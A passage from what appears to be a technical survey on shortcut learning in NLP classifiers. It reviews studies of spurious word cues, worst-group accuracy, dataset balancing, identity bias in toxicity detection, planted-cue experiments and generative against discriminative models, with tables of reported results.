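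A test in which the model edits the text itself is weaker evidence about shortcuts than a test with human edits. If a model replaces "dull" with "gripping" and its prediction changes, those words affect the prediction, but an actor's name elsewhere in the review could still affect it too. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name the important words first made its edits look more like human reasoning, but made them less likely to change its prediction.

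## Accuracy on the examples where a cue misleads

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in an ordinary test set, which avoids the slow work of editing texts and the patterns that editors introduce. They choose a cue, such as the name "Spielberg", and divide the texts that contain it into those where it agrees with the label (positive reviews that mention Spielberg) and those where it conflicts (negative reviews that mention him). A model that relies on the name should do worse on the conflicting texts. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup defined by label and cue together.

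Average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is very low, because the conflicting texts are rare. In the worked example, the additive model with two independent 80% cues is right in 92.8% of reviews but wrong in all of the 4% where both cues conflict with the label. The additive model with one 80% cue gets 90% in both groups, so comparing accuracy between groups detects reliance on a cue only when the cue is strong enough to change predictions.

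Accuracy on rare groups is also hard to measure. If 18 of 20 reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, only two are left for estimating accuracy on reviews where the name misleads. Researchers therefore pool examples across many cues or use very large test sets.

### Finding spurious words by matching contexts

Dividing the data requires a list of spurious cues, and Wang and Culotta tried to produce one automatically. For each occurrence of a word, their program removes the word and searches the data for the most similar context around a different word. It compares up to five words on each side, using vectors from BERT. For example, it matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. It also matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", both from positive sentences.

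The estimated effect of a word w is the average difference in label between its N sentences and their matches:

τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative, and s* is the best match for sentence s. The τ of "refreshing" is large if the label usually changes when the word is replaced.

Many words have no good match in a dataset of 10,662 film-review sentences. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a logistic regression on words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine, using τ and several measures of match quality as features. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger weight (1.3) than τ (0.8). The table shows how well this classifier separated the two kinds of word; guessing would score 0.5.

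| Source of the words | AUROC, trained on the same source | AUROC, trained on another source |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but all the words were strongly associated with a label, so the associations themselves gave little help.

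Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the document classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where a spurious word conflicted with the label, AUROC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where the word agreed with the label. Because the second group was larger, performance on both groups combined gradually declined. A developer who looked only at that combined figure would have kept the spurious words.

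Keeping only words from published sentiment lists worked less well than deleting the probably spurious ones. Those lists omit words such as "typo", which indicates a genuine complaint in a review of a Kindle book. Wang and Culotta didn't train a contextual encoder on the reviews, so their results can't show whether one would also have needed probably spurious words deleted.

### Four models on the same cues

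Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, compared fastText, ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa on ten datasets. ESIM is an LSTM network for inference that normally starts from fixed word vectors, so it is the closest of the four to a word2vec model. For each dataset, they looked for cues that had an uneven label distribution in the training data and a similar one in the test data. They subtracted each model's accuracy on test examples without the cue from its accuracy on those with it.

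The table gives this gap in percentage points for six cues. A model that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of only about 10 points, so the percentage in brackets shows the gap as a share of the largest gap possible at the model's overall accuracy.

| Cue | fastText | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" in SNLI | 30.3 (66%) | 6.8 (54%) | 5.3 (57%) | 4.9 (60%) |
| "no" in SNLI | 18.1 (40%) | 3.3 (26%) | 2.1 (22%) | 2.6 (32%) |
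| "because" in SNLI | 18.9 (41%) | 4.9 (39%) | 5.6 (59%) | 4.3 (53%) |
| "never" in MultiNLI | 29.2 (55%) | 26.4 (58%) | 9.9 (59%) | 10.6 (83%) |
| "no" in MultiNLI | 19.5 (37%) | 20.2 (44%) | 1.2 (7%) | 3.3 (26%) |
| "nothing" in MultiNLI | 25.5 (48%) | 26.8 (59%) | 5.1 (31%) | 4.3 (34%) |

The raw gaps suggest that fastText relies on these words far more than BERT and RoBERTa do. The adjustment removes much of this difference, although BERT's gap for "no" in MultiNLI is still unusually small. The adjustment may remove too much, since a model that relies less on cues should also make fewer errors, which limits how large its gap can be.

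ESIM's gaps were close to BERT's on SNLI, where it was right 87.4% of the time, but close to fastText's on MultiNLI, where it was right only 54.6% of the time. When Huang and Zhu deleted the premises from the MultiNLI test pairs, ESIM still scored 54.6%, so it had apparently learned very little about how the two sentences relate. FastText's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.5%, while BERT's fell from 83.4% to 36.7% and RoBERTa's from 87.2% to 37.8%, barely above the 33.3% for always choosing the same label.

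This fall shows that BERT and RoBERTa used the premises, and Huang and Zhu take it as a sign that the two models are more robust. But the models were trained on complete pairs, so input without a premise was unfamiliar, and a low score on it doesn't mean that they ignore cues in the hypothesis when the premise is present. Feng and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses alone gets 70.1% of examples right.

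Across all 46 cues in the ten datasets, the average size of the gap was 10.2 points for fastText, 7.9 for ESIM, 5.0 for BERT and 4.7 for RoBERTa. This ranking depends heavily on SNLI and MultiNLI, and several smaller datasets don't follow it. In the table, ROCStory covers story endings, COPA causes and effects, ReClor logical reasoning and ARCT arguments.

| Dataset | fastText | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
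|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 21.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| MultiNLI | 22.6 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| ROCStory | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| COPA | 10.9 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| ReClor | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| ARCT | 4.3 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

Some of this is probably noise. Huang and Zhu accepted cues that occurred as few as five times, and an accuracy measured on five examples has a standard error of up to 22 points. ESIM had a gap of 38.2 points for "always" in ARCT, although its overall accuracy (47.5%) was below chance. On RACE, a set of school reading questions, fastText had larger gaps than the other three models, but all four scored between 29% and 31%, and guessing gives 25%.

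### Why a gap can mislead

Huang and Zhu's gap also mixes examples where the cue agrees with the label and examples where it conflicts. Suppose a word occurs with one label 80% of the time and a model always predicts that label when the word appears. The model is right on 80% of the examples with the word. If it is also right on 80% of the examples without the word, the gap is zero, even though the model relies completely on the word when it appears.

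A model can also show a gap without using the cue, because examples that contain the cue may be easier. BERT had a gap of 10.9 points for "threw" in ROCStory. But when Huang and Zhu duplicated test examples until the correct labels were equally common among those with "threw", BERT predicted the labels about equally often. They concluded that it might not have used the cue. The same test gave a clearer result for "no" in MultiNLI, where FastText and ESIM predicted "contradiction" even more often than the training data would suggest, while BERT and RoBERTa did so only moderately.

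Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, studied how models learn to classify pairs of Chinese questions as equivalent or not. They counted a word as biased if it occurred at least three times and had the same label in at least 80% of cases. About 41% of the training pairs contained such a word. BERT, RoBERTa and a similar encoder called ERNIE all learned these pairs faster than the rest. The biased words may have given away the label, or the pairs may have been easier for another reason.

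Their other test compares how often a model predicts a label with how often that label is correct. On one outside dataset, the models over-predicted "equivalent" by about 26 points more when a word tied to that label had the greatest influence on the prediction. Words tied to "not equivalent" showed no such increase. The researchers suspected that word overlap was hiding the effect, since models also tend to call questions equivalent when they share many words. Among pairs that differed by at most one edit, the expected increase appeared, at about 9 points. A test of one cue can therefore miss a shortcut when another cue favors the opposite label.

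### Pooling many words in one test

Serrano and colleagues compared agreeing and conflicting examples directly for many words at once. Their permutation test measures how likely the observed pattern of errors would be if errors fell on the two groups at random. Suppose a model misclassifies only two of the 20 Spielberg reviews, and they are the only two negative ones. Two errors can fall on 20 reviews in 190 ways, and only one puts both on the negative reviews, so p = 1/190, or about 0.005.

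For each label, the researchers took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics, excluding stop words, and pooled the test examples that contained any of them. An example went into both groups if it contained words that suggested different labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each of three datasets: SNLI, QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). They also trained LSTMs initialized with word2vec vectors learned from each dataset's own texts. The table shows p-values before and after they reweighted the training data. For RoBERTa, it gives the largest p-value from the three runs.

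| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, original data | RoBERTa-large, reweighted | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QQP | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |
| QNLI | 0.053 | 0.76 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

On SNLI and QQP, RoBERTa-large clearly did better when the words agreed with the label, so even a large contextual encoder had word-level bias. On QNLI, the evidence that RoBERTa-large was biased was weak, with p-values of 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053 for the three runs, while the LSTM trained on the same data was strongly biased. This difference on QNLI directly supports the idea that encoders sometimes ignore cues that word2vec models use.

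However, the p-values don't measure how much more biased the LSTMs are, because a p-value also depends on the number of errors. If the model in the Spielberg example had made only one error, on a negative review, p would be 0.1 no matter how strongly the model relied on the name. RoBERTa-large probably makes fewer errors than an LSTM, which would give the test less power to detect bias.

### Can balanced data remove the cues?

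To see how far the training data caused the bias, Serrano and colleagues gave each training example i a weight q_i so that no word would predict a label. For every word j and every label y, they aimed for

Σ q_i [i contains j and has label y] / Σ q_i [i contains j] = 1 / (number of labels)

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. No set of weights satisfies thousands of such conditions exactly, so they minimised the squared deviations. The average deviation fell from 0.154 to 0.047 for QQP and from 0.042 to 0.012 for QNLI. For MultiNLI, which already had little single-word bias, it rose from 0.022 to 0.084, and they didn't train models on that version.

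Reweighting weakened the evidence of bias in RoBERTa-large, but the evidence remained very strong on SNLI and QQP. One possible reason is that the deviation for pairs of adjacent words increased in all three datasets, so a model could recover the old associations from phrases. Another is that a higher weight doesn't add variety. If "nobody" occurs in 13 pairs that aren't contradictions, the model still trains on only 13 such pairs, however heavily each is weighted. Some of these exceptions may also be poor examples. SNLI's captions describe photographs, which rarely reveal what someone's favourite thing is. The word "favorite" therefore belongs mostly in neutral hypotheses, and the other pairs that contain it may be odd.

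Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) had already argued in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can't solve the problem. In their toy training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs would prevent this, but the model could still memorise longer phrases. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave no information about the labels in the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation while preserving enough signal.

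They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People assume that an elephant is taller than a zebra unless the context says otherwise, and a model needs similar defaults when a text leaves things out. Balancing the data until such associations disappear would stop the model from learning them.

The dilemma depends on defining "spurious" broadly, as Gardner and colleagues do, so that it also covers genuine cues such as "very good". Balancing only directors' names would leave all the sentiment words informative. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise. Their argument is strongest for tasks such as natural language inference, where thousands of words are weakly associated with the labels and nobody can list the harmful ones.

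### Identity words and toxic comments

Comments that mention certain groups of people are toxic more often than other comments, because those groups are frequent targets of abuse. A toxicity classifier may therefore learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a standard test for this, built from about 450,000 comments on news articles. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment for toxicity, and workers also marked which of eight identities it mentioned. Dividing the comments by identity and label (toxic or not) gives 16 groups, which can overlap. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of these 16 groups.

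A fine-tuned DistilBERT classified 92.2% of test comments correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was only 56.0%. The group results don't support the common use of this 36.2-point gap as a measure of how much the model associates identities with toxicity. Such an association would make the model wrongly flag harmless comments, yet one of its weakest groups was toxic comments about smaller religions, where it recognised only 57.4%. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the model missed many of them whatever they mentioned.

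Koh and colleagues then trained DistilBERT with toxic and harmless comments sampled equally often, without using identity information. Worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%. They also tried group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the higher loss. When they defined the groups partly by whether a comment mentioned Black people, worst-group accuracy was 70.0%, hardly better than with balanced labels alone. The part of the original gap that they could close was therefore mostly due to the rarity of toxic comments.

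The association with identities is easier to see once the labels are balanced. The table shows the errors of a DistilBERT trained with group DRO on the two labels, and the share of test comments in each group that are toxic. These shares are similar in the training data.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
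| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The more often comments about a group are toxic, the more often DistilBERT wrongly flags the harmless ones, with one small exception. A model would produce this pattern if it raised a comment's toxicity score for each identity word according to that word's association with toxicity. A model that ignored identity words might also produce it, if harmless comments about race tend to be angrier or harder to judge than harmless comments about Christians. Koh and colleagues couldn't measure how hard each group's comments are to classify, because they had too few comments to train a model on a single group.

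Ravuru and Srivastava provide evidence that the cues themselves affect predictions. Their program found ten features associated with toxicity in this dataset, six of which contained identity words. When a language model rewrote comments to remove the features but keep the meaning, BERT and RoBERTa both became less likely to predict "toxic". The rewriting often removed several features together, but nine of the ten still affected BERT's predictions in a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others.

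In the same study, BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% and RoBERTa 55.7%, so RoBERTa's longer pretraining brought no improvement. Retraining only the output layer on balanced groups raised accuracy to 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. Since the encoders didn't change, their vectors must already have contained enough information for a better rule. However, the balanced groups also had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, and DistilBERT had reached 69.2% from balancing those two classes alone.

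Other training methods and models have narrowed the gap further. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a worst-group accuracy 4 points above the best result in WILDS. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes newer multilingual models whose gap between average and worst-group accuracy was a third to almost a half smaller than the 19.9 points of DistilBERT with group DRO. Large language models also have uneven accuracy. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which uses a different dataset, their accuracy in detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the group a text was about.

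### Word features and encoders on the same comments

Koh and colleagues tested only DistilBERT. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained three kinds of model on 1.6 million comments from the same website: a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, an LSTM with fixed GloVe vectors (GloVe is a method similar to word2vec), and BERT. They measured AUROC over all test comments and within the comments that mention one identity.

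| Test comments | TF-IDF | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| Mention Christians | 0.707 | 0.888 | 0.929 |
| Mention Muslims | 0.670 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| Mention Black people | 0.674 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
| Mention gay people | 0.669 | 0.783 | 0.848 |

The LSTM and BERT did about equally well overall, but BERT was clearly better on comments about each identity, as would be expected if context helps most where the vocabulary is misleading. The TF-IDF figures are less trustworthy, since 0.740 is very low for so much training data. Bikkanur and Zorian may have calculated AUROC from the model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its probabilities. In that case, a model that caught half of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would score 0.74.

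AUROC within a group can also miss a shortcut, because it depends only on how the model ranks that group's comments against each other. If a linear model adds the same amount to the score of every comment that contains "muslim", the ranking of those comments doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. A more suitable test compares harmless comments about a group with toxic comments that don't mention it.

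Bikkanur and Zorian ran that test on two BERT models, each trained on 360,975 comments. The first model's training set contained ordinary comments, and the second's contained only comments with little or no mention of any identity. The second model was better at separating harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments about other things (AUROC 0.953 against 0.88), and the same was true for gay people (0.944 against 0.87). BERT therefore seems to have learned much of the association from the labelled comments rather than from pretraining. But the second model was worse at separating toxic comments about these groups from harmless comments about other things (0.938 against 0.975 for Muslims). Removing the mentions had also removed examples of the abuse the model was supposed to detect.

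Identity words are not always spurious, either. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested whether replacing one group with another leaves a comment's toxicity unchanged. Two judges both accepted only 13% of the replacements in one set and 29% in another. The rest failed mostly because the new group changed what the comment claimed. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple makes a different claim if the couple is straight. This makes the all-else-equal test harder to apply to identities than to directors' names.

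### What pretrained models learn from rare exceptions

A model can learn not to rely on a cue when some training examples conflict with it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated how much pretrained models depend on such examples in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise usually follows from it. The HANS test set, on which guessing gives 50% accuracy, contains pairs where this rule fails, such as the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists".

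| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| ESIM | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The first and third rows show the same network with and without pretraining, so they isolate the effect of pretraining better than comparing BERT with a word-presence model would. BERT without pretraining could relate every word to every other but scored no better than chance on HANS, so context alone was not enough.

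MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. All the models got worse on HANS, and with 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained ones were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't cause such a drop. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from a few exceptions, but it hadn't taught them the right rule in advance.

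Learning from exceptions also took longer. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier BERT model with less training scored only 53.8% on HANS. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory predicts a similar delay, since a network first learns the cue and then improves mainly through the examples that contradict it. Stopping training when ordinary test accuracy levels off may therefore leave the model with a shortcut that more training would have weakened.

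The benefit of pretraining was much smaller for paraphrases. Most question pairs in QQP that contain exactly the same words are duplicates, but the PAWS test set includes non-duplicates such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT scored 36.1% on PAWS, compared with 40.6% for the same network without pretraining and 42.6% for RoBERTa. QQP has only 247 such exceptions among 364,000 pairs, and they are harder to learn from than the exceptions HANS tests. When Tu and colleagues trained models on examples from each test set, all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples.

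Training BERT on QQP together with inference data from MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 exceptions from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra data helped mainly by making BERT better at learning from those few exceptions.

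## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can test whether a cue causes a model's errors by planting it in the data. For example, they can insert a name into film reviews and choose how often it appears with each label. After training, they place the name in test reviews at random or pair it with the opposite label. The reviews are otherwise the same, so a change in accuracy must come from the name. Comparing accuracy across natural subgroups can't establish this, because the texts that contain a cue may just be harder to classify.

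The design also lets researchers vary the cue's reliability, the number of training examples that contradict it, and the kind of cue. They can't directly set how easily a model picks up the cue, so they have to measure it.

### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why fine-tuned BERT often ignored grammar and relied on word overlap, even though probes could recover a lot of grammatical information from BERT's vectors. They proposed that whether a model uses the right feature or a spurious one depends on how easily it can extract one compared with the other, and on how many training examples contradict the spurious one.

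Their measure of extractability is the minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending the labels of a dataset, block by block, to someone who already has the texts. Sender and receiver train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so

MDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, labels in earlier blocks)

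A classifier that guesses between two labels uses 1 bit to encode each label, while one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 uses about 0.014 bits. If a classifier guesses for the first 50 of 1,000 labels and then reaches 0.99, the total is about 64 bits. If it guesses for the first 500, the total is about 507 bits. Its final accuracy is the same in both cases, so final accuracy does not measure how quickly the classifier learned.

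Relative extractability is the minimum description length (MDL) of the cue divided by the MDL of the genuine feature, so a value above 1 means the genuine feature is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues trained the entire network while measuring MDL, so their figures reflect how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature rather than what a linear probe can find in frozen vectors.

### When a few counterexamples are enough

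The first experiment trained a small LSTM to classify sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The cue was the number 2. A target feature, which took one of four forms, always determined the label. Positive training sequences contained both the cue and the target feature, and negative ones contained neither, except for counterexamples, which contained only the cue. Counterexamples made up between zero and 50% of the 200,000 training sequences.

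| Target feature | MDL of target (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with two equal numbers | 176 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal numbers side by side | 242 | 0.001 |
| First and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.001 |

When the target was the number 1, the LSTM made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences (200) were counterexamples. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the cue.

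The MDL values for the harder targets are only rough. Guessing every label would take 200 kilobits, and two of the targets took more than that because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes. With enough counterexamples, the LSTM learned to recognise each target when the cue was also present, but it could still misclassify sequences that contained the target alone. No training sequence contained the target alone, so the rule "positive if both are present" fitted the data as well as the intended rule.

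### Pretrained encoders and an LSTM on fixed vectors

Lovering and colleagues then used templates to build 20 datasets of English sentences, in which the task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because "ever" needs a negation that applies to it. The cue is the presence of "no" or "not", and a model that labels every sentence with either word as grammatical gets the first example right and the second wrong.

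They trained BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and an LSTM that used GloVe vectors. T5 and GPT-2 are also pretrained networks, though GPT-2's vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples each model needed to classify almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99). The table shows how this share correlated with relative extractability across the datasets, and how many of the 20 target features each model could learn at all.

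| Model | Rank correlation | Targets learned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 20 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 20 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 20 |
| LSTM on GloVe vectors | −0.58 | 11 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 20 |

The easier the target was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When the target was easier than the cue, the pretrained networks used the target even if the cue matched the label perfectly in training.

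The LSTM's main problem was learning the target grammatical rules. Their MDL ranged from 93 to 443 bits for BERT and from 946 to 5,872 bits for the LSTM, so the LSTM's easiest rule was harder to learn than BERT's hardest. This supports the idea that contextual encoders rely less on word cues because they can learn a better alternative more easily. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of context from that of pretraining, since BERT's whole network was pretrained while only the LSTM's word vectors were.

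In pilot studies, standard bag-of-words and convolutional models couldn't solve the tasks. A model that only records which words are present can't represent which part of a sentence "not" applies to, and if negation matches the label in training, the model has no better feature to use.

All this evidence is correlational. Lovering and colleagues point out that they didn't show that making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it.

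### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

To vary the pretraining, Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the standard RoBERTa. They fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical rules with one of five surface rules that gave the same labels. In some versions, they replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

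| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (standard RoBERTa) | Sometimes none |

In one task, the grammatical rule was whether the sentence contained an irregular past-tense verb, and the surface rule was whether it was in title case. The standard RoBERTa needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences to adopt the grammatical rule. The amount of text may not be the only reason the models differed, because Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets.

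One of the surface rules was whether the sentence contained "the", a cue that a word-presence model could easily use. The standard RoBERTa usually followed the grammatical rule instead, even without any counterexamples in training, and none of the other models did. RoBERTa's preference for the grammatical rule varied with the surface rule it was paired with. The models tended strongly to rely on title case but showed little tendency to rely on sentence length.

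### Cues that are not single words

Zhou and colleagues planted a wider range of cues in three datasets: Yelp reviews with one to five stars, short comments labelled with one of four emotions, and beer reviews with ratings of how the beer feels in the mouth. Their simplest cue was the word "honestly". In the Yelp data, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. To vary the cue, they drew from 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking".

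They also added a sentence giving the place of writing, with countries more common at one end of the scale and cities at the other. The test texts named countries and cities that did not appear in training. For style, a language model rewrote the texts in a formal or casual style, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In the beer reviews, the cue was either the mention of a side topic (aroma or appearance) or the reviewer's opinion of the aroma.

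The table shows how far macro F1, the average F1 over the labels, fell when Zhou and colleagues reversed the association at test time. The last two rows are for beer reviews and the others for emotions.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| One of 15 similar phrases | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
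| Formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Side topic mentioned | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The country or city had little effect on the Llama models, which are much larger than BERT, but style affected them almost as much as it affected BERT. On Yelp, the effect of style was smaller, with drops of 3 to 25 points compared with 21 to 33 for BERT. Three of the smaller drops in the table (11.0 and 8.9 for Llama 2 13B, and 1.0 for Llama 2 7B) weren't statistically significant.

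In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the inserted word "honestly" lowered the scores of two Llama models by 32.0 and 22.9 points, contrary to their argument that single inserted words are too simple to affect large language models much. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Llama 3 8B was the most affected of the four models when the cue was the opinion of the aroma, perhaps because better pretraining also makes subtle cues easier to detect.

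A defence that works against one kind of cue can fail against another. A2R selects the sentences most relevant to the label. When the cue was a country or city on Yelp, A2R lost 0.4 points and BERT lost 33.4. That cue is confined to one sentence, which A2R can leave out. Style affects every sentence, and when the formal and casual styles were reversed, A2R lost 32.0 points and BERT lost 21.5.

### Shortcuts that a word-presence model cannot take

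A model whose only features are which words are present can't use some of these cues. If the test names didn't appear in training, it has no weights for them and can't tell a country from a city. BERT can, and its accuracy on emotions fell from 91.5% to 33.7% when the association was reversed. A classifier on averaged word2vec vectors could probably use this shortcut too, since country names tend to have similar vectors, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

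A word-presence model could fully use only one of the five surface rules in Warstadt and colleagues' experiment. Its binary features record whether "the" is present, but not whether "the" is the first word or comes before "a". They also don't record title case if the vocabulary is in lower case, as it usually is. They capture sentence length in part, because longer sentences contain more of the vocabulary. RoBERTa could use all five rules and had a strong tendency to use title case.

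A word-presence model could detect only some features of style. It would give large weights to "doth" and "thou", and could then recognise much of the imitation Shakespeare, but it could not detect long clauses or unusual word order.

But a limited input doesn't always protect a model. In a beer review, "awful" may describe the aroma or how the beer feels in the mouth. A word-presence model has to give the word the same weight in both cases, so it can't ignore the opinion of the aroma even if the training data includes many counterexamples. An encoder can learn to distinguish the two uses, although Llama 3 8B evidently didn't.

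### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, which means they estimate the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be under each label, then picks the label that makes the text most probable. Naive Bayes does this with word frequencies, and GPT-2 can do it after training on texts that each begin with their label.

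Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found that generative text classifiers rely on shortcuts. They had a language model rewrite film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, and paired slang with positive reviews and Shakespearean English with negative ones. When 90% of the training data followed this pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the generative GPT-2. Earlier studies, mostly of images, had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

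Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. This figure presumably comes from data in which most styles still matched the labels, because a model that fails on one of the four combinations of style and label can't score above 75% on a test set where all four are equally common.

Their explanation is that a generative classifier has to model everything about the text that varies with the label, including style, while a discriminative one can ignore whatever it doesn't need. This explanation is incomplete, because perfect versions of both would make the same predictions, so the difference must arise from what the models fail to learn. In a simpler experiment, Kasa and colleagues used numeric data and two small networks of nearly equal size. As they added irrelevant inputs, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network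 lost little accuracy.

They also compared worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments toxicity data. The last column gives results for a GPT-2 trained to predict the text followed by the label. To classify, the model predicts only the label.

| Model size and training | BERT | Generative GPT-2 | GPT-2 with label last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, no pretraining | 43.3% | 27.1% | 52.9% |
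| 120 million parameters, no pretraining | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| Standard pretrained version | 44.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% |

The generative GPT-2 did worst in every row. In the models without pretraining, moving the label to the end removed this disadvantage, so how GPT-2 reaches a label seems to matter more than the fact that it is a language model. Pretraining made little difference to BERT here. Each model was trained with only one random seed, so small differences may be noise.

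Kasa and colleagues also tested a 3-million-parameter generative GPT-2, which had a worst-group accuracy of zero. This result probably has nothing to do with identities, although they treat it as a complete failure on the hardest group. The model's accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 of 0.833 are what a classifier would score by labelling every comment harmless when 88.6% of them are.

### Which of two features wins

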